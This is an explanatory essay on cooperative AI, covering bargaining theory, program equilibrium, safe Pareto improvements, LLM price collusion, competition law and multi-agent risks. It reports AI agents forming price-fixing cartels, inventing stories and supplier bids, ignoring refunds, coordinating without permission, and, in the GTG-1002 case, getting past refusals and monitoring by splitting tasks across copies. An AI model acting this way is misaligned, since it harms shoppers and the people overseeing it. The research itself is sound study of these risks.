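Stastny and colleagues' remedy was to give an agent a set of fairness rules it could accept. If its counterpart seems to be following a different rule in good faith, the agent draws again from its set. It punishes only real cheating. In the Bach-or-Stravinsky game, pairs of such agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no rule in common.

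This flexibility can be exploited. Suppose the first agent in the table accepts both rules and the second accepts only Nash's. They will end up at deal B, so the flexible agent's principal gets 6. That is better than 0, but anyone who expects to meet flexible agents does best by sending a stubborn one, and two stubborn agents get nothing. Stastny and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off and do not claim to have removed it. They also assumed that each agent knew exactly what the other wanted, whereas someone selling a bicycle usually doesn't know this about the buyer.

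### Programs that read each other's code

Software agents have an advantage over human negotiators because they can let each other inspect how they will decide. *Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) shows what this makes possible in games where each player submits a program that reads the other players' code and then chooses an action.

In the prisoner's dilemma version of the bicycle sale, where mutual candour was worth 3 each and mutual bluffing 1 each, Rowan and Celine could both submit a program that is candid if the other program is identical to it and bluffs otherwise. The two programs read each other and, because they match, are candid, so Rowan and Celine each get 3. If Rowan submits anything else, Celine's program bluffs and Rowan gets at most 1. Neither can gain by changing programs, even though the sale happens only once and no court enforces a promise.

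Tennenholtz also proved a much more general result. It covers any combination of payoffs that the players could achieve and that gives each player at least as much as that player could get if all the others tried to hold the payoff down. Some set of programs produces that combination, and no player gains by switching to a different program. The proof assumes that each program can read the code the others will actually run, and that nobody can swap programs afterwards. Developers might not like the first condition, since an agent's inner workings are what they sell.

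Checking for an identical copy is also fragile. If another team writes the same program with one extra space, the two versions will bluff against each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) discusses two repairs, one of which is a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate. But if the other agent is a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what it will do.

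The other repair, from *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018), uses simulation. With some small probability, say 5%, the program is candid without simulating its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies what that program did. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, but the 5% chance ends the chain after 20 runs on average. The last program in the chain is candid, so every program before it is candid too. A program that always bluffs gets 5 in the 5% of cases where its opponent doesn't check and 1 in the rest. It averages 1.2, compared with the 3 it could have had.

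An agent can simulate another by running a copy of it, without having to prove anything about its neural network. Simulation works less well with more than two players. With three, each simulation starts nearly two more on average, so the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, so that they can agree on when to stop. They also prove that without shared random numbers, simulation cannot reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

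Researchers have begun to try these ideas on language models, which can write the programs themselves. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) found that the models wrote some cooperative programs and some deceptive ones. The same kind of condition could also help with private information. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* considers agents that disclose information conditionally. Rowan's agent might, for example, reveal its limit only to an agent that has committed not to raise the price in response.

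That still leaves the choice between deals A and B, since both meet the conditions of Tennenholtz's theorem. Each principal can submit a program that accepts only the deal the principal prefers. By reading the code, each agent would learn that the other won't yield, but neither would gain a reason to yield itself. Transparency works well in the prisoner's dilemma because both sides already know which outcome they are aiming for.

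### Making failed talks less costly

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) try to make the consequences of a disagreement milder without resolving it. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. They call it safe if this holds however the negotiators would have behaved, so the parties can accept it without first agreeing on what would otherwise have happened.

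In one example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert with oil under it. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. A country with an army can invade a country without one, so both commissions will raise armies. If both then demand the desert, the countries go to war. The countries trust their commissions to choose well but can't predict what they will do.

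The countries can improve on this by giving their commissions new instructions. Neither commission may raise an army, and both must treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. The table lists Aliceland's payoff first.

| What the commissions do | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the unarmed commissions act on | What the countries really get without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
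| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions now face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same demands. In three of the four cases the countries get what they would have got with armies, and in the fourth a harmless quarrel replaces a war. Suppose each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, which is the balanced solution of the armed game. War then breaks out one time in 16, and each country gets 0.75 on average. Under the new instructions, each gets an average of 1. The countries don't need to know how likely war is, because the change cannot hurt them whatever the probability.

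Each country's instruction has to depend on the other's, because if Aliceland disarmed alone, Bobbesia could arm and gain 5 while Aliceland lost 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that programs can meet this condition by reading each other's instructions, so their proposal relies on the same transparency as Tennenholtz's.

It also assumes that negotiators ignore any option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels. The second assumption is more doubtful. People often settle on a deal because something about it stands out, such as a round number or a river on the map, and Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that such context could lead negotiators to play the two games differently. Language models may well have the same weakness, since an instruction about armies and one about envoys could prompt different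 behaviour even with identical payoffs.

A safe improvement can also lead the parties to bargain harder. Once war is ruled out, Aliceland has less reason to appoint a cautious commission. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. It expects agents to accept a safe improvement only if joining does not encourage the other side to raise its demands. To be sure of that, an agent would have to know what its opponent would have demanded if the agent had refused to join, which is harder to check than what the opponent will do now.

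If more than one safe improvement exists, the parties may bargain over which to adopt. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine an alternative in which Aliceland annexes the desert peacefully whenever both countries demand it. Aliceland would prefer that version, but Bobbesia wouldn't. They advise going along with whichever version the other side wants, since both prevent the war. That is sensible when war is the main worry, though it again rewards the stubborn party.

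DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024) seek a stronger guarantee in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, which studies programs that bargain as usual and then renegotiate if the result would be wasteful. Under certain assumptions about what the agents believe, no agent ends up worse off than if it had fully given in. In the example of deals A and B, the first party would get at least 6 and the second at least 2, whereas two stubborn agents would otherwise get nothing. But an agent that can count on 6 after a failed negotiation has little reason to accept B during it, so moral hazard remains a worry.

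Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, let the players pay each other. In one of their games, two drivers speed towards each other and can each dare or swerve. If both dare, they get −9 each. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. The second driver can also concede, but this gives that driver 0 and the first driver 8, so no sensible driver would choose it. The drivers agree in advance to settle the contest with tokens and then act on the result. If the tokens come up as "first dares, second swerves", the second driver concedes and the first pays 3 in compensation, so they get 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. If the tokens come up as both daring, each driver gets −2 instead of −9. In randomly generated games, such payments made safe improvements available much more often than earlier methods did.

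The Center on Long-Term Risk is interested in the same methods for much larger threats. One proposal is to build an agent that cares slightly more about something harmless than about its principal's real interests. If the agent hated the sight of a particular number, for example, a blackmailer would do better to threaten to display that number than to threaten real damage, and carrying out the threat would hurt nobody. The group cites single combat, in which two champions fought in place of their armies, as a historical precedent. This work is mostly theoretical so far. The group plans to test whether AI models make commitments that would rule out safe improvements later, and says it has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about the concept.

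### Experiments with negotiating agents

Experiments on automated negotiation have a longer history. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition held its fifteenth edition in 2025. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) describes that year's two challenges, which were negotiating several deals and running many negotiations at once in a simulated supply chain.

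Language models have made it possible for people who can't program to enter such contests. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) asked participants in an international competition to write and refine prompts for negotiating agents, then ran about 120,000 negotiations between those agents across various scenarios. They concluded that theories of human negotiation remain useful for AI agents, but that researchers also need new theory to explain what happens only between AIs. They note that large multinational companies have already begun to use autonomous negotiators at scale. This supports the claim that such research is useful, because knowing which prompts make a better negotiator is worth money to anyone who sells or uses one.

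Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a whole market in which agents for invented customers search for businesses, ask questions, sometimes negotiate, and pay, while other agents act for the businesses. The researchers built it to measure how much both sides gain in total and how easily manipulation or bias distorts the results. A developer that cared only about winning deals for its customers would have little need to measure the total gain. The software is freely available, so critics of Microsoft can run their own tests with it.

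Both studies used made-up situations, but Anthropic's office market, where the bicycle changed hands, involved real people and their belongings. In the version that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. Each agent worked from an interview of less than ten minutes, and one bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another agent, while arranging an outing with a colleague's dog, made up a story about moving into a new home.

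The employees' instructions seem to have made little difference. Some asked their agents to be friendly and others told them to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Sellers who wanted an aggressive agent got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices. After allowing for that, Anthropic found no statistically significant benefit, and aggressive buyers did not pay less. Anthropic acknowledges that this seems at odds with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which how people prompted their agents did affect the results. A friendly office may be a poor setting for testing the effects of aggressive bargaining.

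### When one side has the stronger model

Nash's formula depends only on the possible deals and the no-deal payoffs, not on the negotiator's skill. In Anthropic's experiment, these were the same whichever model represented a person, but the choice of model still affected the results, and not only for the bicycle. In the two copies of the market that mixed models, people with Claude Opus completed about two more deals than people with the smaller Haiku. Anthropic estimates that, for the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the market's median price of $12.

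People did not clearly prefer the results Opus got them. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. People who can't tell that their agent has done badly will not complain or switch to a better one, so competition between developers may not protect them.

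The estimates also show why developers might profit from an arms race between their customers. Suppose a buyer and a seller both use Haiku. If the seller upgrades to Opus, the price rises by $2.68. If the buyer then upgrades too, it falls by $2.45, which leaves the price 23 cents higher than at the start and both people paying for a more expensive model. Adding the two effects together is rough, but any advantage that comes purely from haggling must partly cancel out when both sides have it.

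Both customers could still benefit if better agents found more trades worth making. Anthropic's figures don't clearly show this. The market that counted, where everyone had Opus, produced 186 of the 782 deals across all four copies of the market, slightly less than a quarter. But the number of deals is a crude measure of value, and in an office where people are mostly selling things they no longer want, even a weak agent may find most of the good trades.

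Stronger models might have bigger advantages elsewhere, such as in guessing an opponent's limit or making a binding demand first. Anthropic warns that agents in commercial markets could trick each other into revealing information or taking actions their principals never wanted. Its experiment did not test this, and the two models are now a year old.

### Where developers' interests and the public's diverge

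A developer gains when its agents strike good deals for its customers. The public shares that interest up to a point, because a failed sale helps nobody, and research on why talks fail is useful to both. Their interests differ when an agent wins a better price from another agent, because its principal gains what the other principal loses. The developer can charge for that bargaining skill, but it doesn't make society as a whole richer.

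People outside the deal may lose as well. Nash's product includes only the gains of the parties to the deal, so a price-fixing deal between two sellers' agents can score very well even though shoppers lose. The other rules for choosing between deals A and B also leave out outsiders. A deal that is fair to the two agents can therefore be unfair to everybody else, and making the agents better at agreeing would not help.

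Threats divide the interests of customers and the public in a less obvious way. An agent that can make a credible threat gets its principal a larger share, and in most cases it never has to carry the threat out. Customers who benefit have no reason to object. The rest of the public bears part of the risk that two such agents will clash, and that risk grows with the damage the agents can do. Safe improvements would reduce the risk without weakening either side's bargaining power, so developers could in principle sell them to everyone. But such a safeguard works only against opponents with compatible ones, and customers can't easily tell when it has prevented a disaster.

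The research on bargaining therefore gives the usefulness claim mixed support. Studies of prompts, prices and customer satisfaction are close to product development, even when their results are awkward for the seller. The work on safe improvements has little to do with any current product. It came mostly from universities and the Center on Long-Term Risk, and the US National Science Foundation supported Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper. The Center on Long-Term Risk is still preparing a pitch to persuade AI companies that the subject matters. For now, it plans to ask them only to avoid ruling out safe improvements by accident, where doing so takes little effort.

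## Collusion between AI agents

Two shops that sell the same bicycle and together keep its price high have escaped a prisoner's dilemma. Holding the price corresponds to candour between Rowan's and Celine's agents, and undercutting the other shop corresponds to bluffing. Whatever helps two agents get 3 each instead of 1 each can therefore also help two shops' agents keep bicycles expensive. The difference is that shoppers, who are not part of the deal, pay more when the shops' agents cooperate.

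All four skills from the 2020 agenda can also help agents collude. An agent that understands its rival can foresee that a price cut will start a price war. If the agents can communicate, they can name a price, and if they can commit themselves, their threats to retaliate become believable. A website that lists every seller's prices is an institution that exposes cheating within minutes. Collusion need not involve prices. Anderson also counts the 2026 OpenAI incident as collusion, because agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated without permission.

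### When a high price can last

Suppose the two shops could make a total profit of π each week if both charged what a monopolist would charge. They split it, so each earns π/2. A shop that undercuts by a dollar takes all the customers and earns almost π that week. The other shop then cuts its price to cost for ever, and neither makes a profit again. Let δ be the weight a shop puts on next week's profit compared with this week's, where 0 means that next week doesn't matter and 1 means that it matters just as much. Holding the price is worth

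π/2 + δ(π/2) + δ²(π/2) + … = (π/2)/(1 − δ).

Undercutting is worth π to a shop, so the high price can last if (π/2)/(1 − δ) ≥ π, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. For example, if π is $100 and δ is 0.9, holding the high price is worth $500 to a shop and undercutting is worth $100.

With n shops, each earns π/n by keeping the price high but could take all of π by undercutting the others, so the condition for collusion to last becomes δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. Four shops need a δ of at least 0.75 and ten need at least 0.9, which is one reason economists worry most about collusion in markets with few sellers.

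Software makes the condition easy to meet because a pricing program can respond to a rival the same day, and a business that discounts next year's profit by 5% discounts tomorrow's by just over 0.01%. But meeting the condition means only that a high price can last once the sellers have reached it, and a permanent price war is just as stable. Human cartels usually move from a price war to high prices by talking, which is illegal and leaves evidence, so it matters a great deal whether programs can do the same without talking.

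### Programs that learned to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that fairly simple programs can collude. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table. Each row is a situation, each column is a price the program could charge, and each entry estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. In the main experiment, the situation was just the two sellers' prices in the previous period. With 15 possible prices for each seller, the table had 225 rows and 3,375 entries.

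After every period, the program updates the entry for what it has just done:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate α controls how fast new experience replaces old. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.9 and the old estimate is 100. If the program earns 30 and the best estimate in its new situation is 90, the term in brackets is 111 and the old estimate rises to 101.65. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but it sometimes tries a random one, often at first and less over time. It has no information about how demand works and no instruction to cooperate.

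The simulated market had two sellers with similar but not identical products, and customers could also buy nothing. The table applies the market's demand formula to 100 potential customers, with a cost of $1 for each item. The middle column uses a price the programs often settled on.

| | Competition | Common result | Full collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $1.47 | $1.78 | $1.92 |
| Customers who buy | 94 | 83 | 73 |
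| Profit per seller | $22.29 | $32.30 | $33.75 |
| Profit index | 0 | 0.87 | 1 |

The profit index is actual profit minus competitive profit, divided by monopoly profit minus competitive profit. At $1.78, the sellers earn most of what a perfect cartel would. Eighty-three customers pay 31 cents more than they would under competition, and another 11 buy nothing.

Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of settings for how the programs learned and explored. The average index was between 0.7 and 0.9 across these combinations, and 0.85 in the version they studied most closely. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four, so adding sellers helped shoppers but did not restore competition.

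High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a program might not have learned that undercutting is profitable. To check, the researchers waited until the programs had settled and then forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. If the price had been $1.78, the other program cut its own by about 13%, to roughly $1.54, whether the forced cut was large or small. Both prices then gradually returned to their earlier level, usually within five to seven periods. This retaliation made the forced cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

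The endless price war in the derivation never appeared in the experiments, where the punishment was much milder. Programs that never returned to high prices after a price cut would have been stuck in a war as soon as one of them tried a low price at random. The programs also priced almost competitively when the researchers made them give little weight to future profits. With δ at 0.35, the index fell to 0.16. That fits the theory, since high prices in this market require a δ of at least about 0.4. The threshold is below one half because some customers prefer the rival's product, so a seller gains less by undercutting.

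The most obvious objection is that the programs learn slowly. With mid-range settings, they took 850,000 periods on average to settle, or about eight years if prices change every five minutes. Sellers could train their programs in a simulation first, but Calvano and colleagues found that this helps only partly. When they paired trained programs with new partners, the index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.2. It then climbed again in less than a tenth of the original time, which could still mean up to ten months.

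The market was also unusually stable, and both sellers used the same kind of program. When a competitor entered and left at random, the index fell below 0.6. Calvano and colleagues acknowledged these limits and presented the work as a proof of concept. In 2020, a shop owner could reasonably have concluded that nobody would run such a program for years hoping it would learn to collude.

### Language models with a pricing job

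Language models remove most of the delay. They need no training for a particular market and take instructions in plain language, so *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) treats them as plausible candidates for real pricing work. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) ran two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 in the same simulated market for just 300 periods. In each period, each copy received its costs, both sellers' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. It could not send messages to its rival and was not told that the rival was a computer.

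The researchers compared two sets of instructions. Both made long-run profit the top priority and told the model to explore different pricing strategies. One also told the model to avoid actions that "undermine profitability", while the other included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither mentioned cooperation, retaliation or price wars.

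The researchers ran each version 21 times, and both led to prices above the competitive level. The version that repeated the point about profit led to substantially higher prices and total profits close to the monopoly maximum. Models with these instructions already had the information that lower prices usually increase sales, since they gave that answer when the researchers asked. The wording seems to have changed their focus. A shop owner who tried both prompts would probably keep the more profitable one, and could end up with a colluding agent without meaning to fix prices.

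Fish and colleagues then looked for the reason in the notes the models had written. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers restarted the runs from an early period and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices. This experiment, which could not be done with a human manager, is good evidence that notes about avoiding price wars are one cause of the higher prices. There are probably other causes, since fewer than one sentence in 300 mentioned price wars.

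The models' behaviour was also roughly consistent with a system of rewards and punishments. When one lowered its price, the other tended to follow and to stay lower for several periods. Some prices went above the monopoly level, however, which fits less well. A perfect cartel would not charge that much, because both sellers would earn less, so part of the result may be excessive caution rather than skilful collusion. Shoppers overpay in both cases, but a cautious model might lower its prices as it improves, whereas a skilful one would not.

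GPT-4 is now an old model, but in the August 2026 version of their paper, Fish and colleagues say their results still hold with GPT-5.2 set to reason at length, when demand is noisy, and when the sellers use different pricing agents. Agents can also collude by dividing up a market, as they did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), where they chose how much of several goods to sell.

In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic tested a larger group, placing three to eight agents in a pricing game. Each had the same wholesale cost of 10 and was told to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic reports that the agents still colluded after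 it removed every direct channel, using a public list to match each other's prices to the penny.

The version with messages is convincing evidence of collusion because the agents wrote down what they were doing. Matching prices are weaker evidence because sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices under fierce competition. How far the price stayed above 10 matters more, but Anthropic's account omits this figure. Agents might also be able to communicate in ways their overseers don't notice, so innocent-looking messages cannot rule out collusion.

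Real shops have many products and customers who wait for sales, unlike these games, and such differences could make collusion harder. There is little direct evidence from real shops yet. Fish and colleagues list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the businesses that have recently adopted generative AI for pricing. They also cite a 2026 study by Adams and others, which found that companies using AI pricing increased their markups faster. That could be a sign of collusion, but AI may just be good at working out what customers will pay.

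### Cartels in a vending-machine game

Some examples of collusion come from Vending-Bench, a test of business skill developed by Andon Labs. According to Anthropic, the test has a language model run a simulated vending-machine business. In the Arena version, several models each run a machine at the same location and compete for customers. They are instructed to do whatever it takes to make money. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later joined cartels there too, although it otherwise behaved better than Claude Opus 4.7 and earned more.

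Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 offers an explanation for the bad behaviour of Opus 4.7. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, and found that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". It removed the training for Opus 4.8. The explanation does not specifically mention cartels, but Anderson, at the Cooperative AI Foundation, applied it to them.

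Without the training, Claude made less money on the single-player test, where models start with $500 and run the business for a simulated year. At the highest effort setting, Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 and Opus 4.8 with $2,992. At the next setting down, they finished with $7,971 and $5,787. Anthropic attributes the difference to Opus 4.8 being easier to scam and worse at negotiating with other agents. The training had apparently made Claude a tougher but less honest negotiator, and Anthropic said it was looking for a way to make Claude tougher without making it less honest.

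The change seems to have worked at first, and Anderson writes that the bad behaviours "disappeared". But in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs judged that when the model declined to do something unethical, it seemed to do so more to avoid bad consequences than on ethical grounds. In one case it turned down a deal with a rival as "risky and probably against the rules", whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written that "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion". An agent that declines only because it might get caught could still act unethically when detection seems unlikely.

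Cartels soon reappeared in tests described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, from June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices when it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. It also planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Either Anthropic had brought back training with similar effects, or the earlier training was never the only cause.

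TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes how the next model, Opus 5, set a record score while inventing supplier bids, ignoring refunds and breaking truces. If those were truces over prices, breaking them was dishonest towards the other sellers but good for customers. An agent that always keeps its word would also keep a price-fixing agreement, so training agents to be trustworthy partners will not by itself protect customers.

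These are still simulations, and the models often identify them as such. Opus 4.8 sometimes reasoned about what punishments the game's designers might have programmed. Telling a model to do whatever it takes also encourages ruthlessness, though a hurried shop owner could easily write a similar instruction.

### What competition law can reach

Competition law mostly punishes agreements rather than high prices. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade. Two shop owners who watch each other's prices and each decide alone not to start a price war have not broken it. Calvano and colleagues explain that authorities have been lenient towards such tacit collusion partly because they thought people could rarely achieve it. That reason no longer holds if software achieves it routinely.

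Some cases involving software are legally ordinary. If two owners agree on a price and have their agents charge it, the owners have formed a cartel and the agents are its tools. In a separate article on competition policy, Calvano and colleagues describe several ways algorithms can help people collude that raise no new legal issue.

Competitors who buy their pricing software from the same supplier are harder to judge. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024, alleging that landlords gave it private lease data, which it used to recommend rents to their competitors. In November 2025, the department proposed a settlement, subject to a judge's approval. Under the settlement, RealPage, which did not admit wrongdoing, would stop using competitors' private data when recommending rents, would train its models on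 such data only once it was at least a year old, and would accept a court-appointed monitor.

Those terms are aimed at the pooling of private information. They would not have stopped the programs in the pricing experiments, whose only information about their rivals was the prices those rivals charged.

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, goes further. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method used by two or more parties that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. Two shops that run the same language model and feed it each other's prices might well fit that description. But the law prohibits such an algorithm only when people use it as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or when someone coerces others into adopting its prices. The law also makes it easier to sue, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts at the outset that tend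 to rule out independent decisions. Agents that arrive at a high price separately, without their principals knowing, still seem to fall outside its main prohibition.

Anthropic's agents with a private channel are a difficult case because they explicitly agreed on minimum prices. If shops' agents did this in a real market, the shops' owners would not have made the agreement or even read it, and a court would have to decide whether an agent's promise counts as its owner's. Daniel Glad, a senior official in charge of American criminal antitrust enforcement, said in a 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues that "'The model did it' is not compliance," which suggests that prosecutors will consider ignorance a poor excuse.

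Regulators may not be able to prevent collusion by controlling the instructions companies give their agents, since neither prompt in the GPT-4 experiment looks suspicious. Testing how agents behave is more promising. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a company's algorithm and run it in a copy of the market, which they could never do with a human manager. Fish and colleagues showed, by rewinding their runs, that language models allow even more detailed tests. However, an investigator would need the exact model, prompt and notes from the time, which companies may not have kept.

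Transparency can help a buyer and a seller trust each other, but it can be harmful between two sellers. Fish and colleagues cite advice from the law firm Winston & Strawn that companies should disclose nothing publicly about their pricing algorithms, because regulators could interpret disclosure as communication with competitors. The advice makes sense given Tennenholtz's theorem about programs that read each other's code, because for two sellers the cooperative outcome could be the monopoly price.

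### Liability and the source of the money

The Justice Department sued RealPage even though it was a software supplier, not a landlord. If AI agents set prices for competing shops, both the shops and the agents' developers could face similar claims. Several developers are moving towards that business. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), for example, cites a blueprint that Anthropic publishes for building shopping and merchant agents with Claude. Research showing that ordinary instructions can produce collusive prices makes it harder for anyone in this market to argue later that the harm was unforeseeable.

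This counts against the simple version of the usefulness claim, which is that the research mainly supplies abilities developers need. A developer has no need for an economist to show that its product overcharges the public, though it may want to know so that it can avoid lawsuits or sell a safer agent to cautious shops. This use of the research is hard to object to, because shoppers benefit too.

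Calvano and colleagues acknowledge support from the Digital Chair initiative at the Toulouse School of Economics, but don't list the initiative's own backers. Fish and colleagues received support from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, partly through programmes for outside researchers, as well as from the US National Science Foundation, Harvard and a US–Israeli science foundation. Their results were awkward for all three developers. Neither paper credits the Cooperative AI Foundation. The basic theory and the main experiments on pricing came from economics, so cooperative AI deserves little credit for this topic, and critics would be wrong to say that developers invented it.

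Anthropic ran its own pricing game and published the result. Andon Labs is a separate company, but it has worked with Anthropic on other projects and tests Anthropic's models before release, so it is not a completely independent critic. It has still repeatedly published embarrassing findings about those models.

Anthropic's system cards give the selection claim a little more support. The card for Opus 4.8, a model that had mostly stopped misbehaving, discussed Vending-Bench twice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 calls that model the company's most aligned yet on its own automated audit, and the card's table of contents lists no section on Vending-Bench, the test in which Opus 5 invented bids and ignored refunds. The omission may have an innocent reason, such as a change in the standard set of tests. But no law requires developers to report how their agents treat competitors and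 customers in a market, so for now each company decides for each release whether to include such a test.

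## How groups of agents fail when each agent seems safe

Price-fixing is the group failure researchers have studied most closely, but there are many others. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) tried to list such failures, leaving out risks that a single AI system could pose in much the same way. Lewis Hammond is research director at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the report. Of its 44 authors, seven listed an affiliation with Google DeepMind, one with Anthropic and one with Meta, and most of the others worked at universities or non-profits. Three of the 44 had also co-written the 2020 agenda. According to the report, being an author does not mean endorsing every claim in it.

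### Three failures and seven causes

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' goals and by whether cooperation between them is wanted. Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but still get in each other's way. Two self-driving cars may both aim to avoid a crash, for example, but one has learned to give way on the left and the other on the right. Conflict happens when agents with different goals fail to reach a deal that would suit them all, as when two agents both bluff. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, such as price-fixing.

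The report then names seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. The table gives an invented example of each.

| Risk factor | Example |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | A seller's agent can't tell whether a buyer's limit is real, so it asks too much and loses the sale. |
| Network effects | One agent misreads a delivery date. Ten others copy it, and the next agent takes their agreement as confirmation. |
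| Selection pressures | Customers keep the agents that get the best prices, and those happen to be the agents that lie. |
| Destabilising dynamics | Two trading agents both sell when the price falls, so each sale sets off another. |
| Commitment and trust | Two agents irrevocably demand 60% of the same thing. |
| Emergent agency | One agent finds addresses, another writes letters and a third takes payments. Together they can run a fraud that none could run alone. |
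| Multi-agent security | An attacker takes over one agent, and the others follow the instructions it sends. |

Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that people and companies can fail in all these ways too. AI agents differ partly because they are easy to copy, so a flaw in one model can turn up in a million agents at once. The Cooperative AI Foundation said when it announced the report that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged.

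Several recommendations fall mainly on developers. Hammond and colleagues object that companies build and test AI systems in isolation, even though the systems will soon interact. They want tests of how models behave among other agents, including whether groups become better at manipulation or at getting round safeguards. Only developers can run such tests before a model's release. The report's governance section also covers restrictions on development and deployment, and liability for harm that several systems cause together. Developers have little commercial reason to want either. Eighteen months later, Anderson could find only two examples of multi-agent testing in developers' system cards: Vending-Bench Arena and some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5.

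### Why safety does not simply add up

Some safety properties can hold for every AI agent in a group but not for the group as a whole, just as a stack of stable bricks can fall over. Not every property behaves this way, since a wall of fireproof bricks is fireproof.

Groups of agents can fail because small errors accumulate. If each agent in a chain of 50 makes a serious mistake 1% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Adding agents to check the work may help less than it seems. Three reviewers who each miss 10% of mistakes would all miss the same one only 0.1% of the time if their errors were independent, but three copies of the same model might miss nearly the same 10%.

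A harmful job can also be made up of tasks that each look harmless. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage. According to Anderson, the hackers got past both Claude's refusals and Anthropic's monitoring by having Claude break the work into innocent-looking tasks and give them to other copies of itself. Anderson also cites Makins and colleagues, who showed that monitoring each agent separately does not catch this kind of attack. The hackers split up the work deliberately, but agents could also combine harmless-looking tasks into something harmful without anyone planning it.

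### Two agents that would each ask permission

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) argues that an agent might want to be corrigible because its overseer may know something the agent doesn't. Suppose an agent thinks an action is equally likely to bring its overseer a gain of 3 or a loss of 1. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. If the agent asks first, an overseer who knows the true value will allow the action when it is good and block it when it is bad, so asking is worth 1.5 on average.

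Asking is less attractive if the overseer makes mistakes. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, measure this with a number β, which is larger the more randomly the overseer chooses. If the agent's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it will ask whenever

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

When σ and β both equal 1, the limit is 0.5, so an agent that expects a gain of 0.48 asks permission and one that expects 0.55 acts without it.

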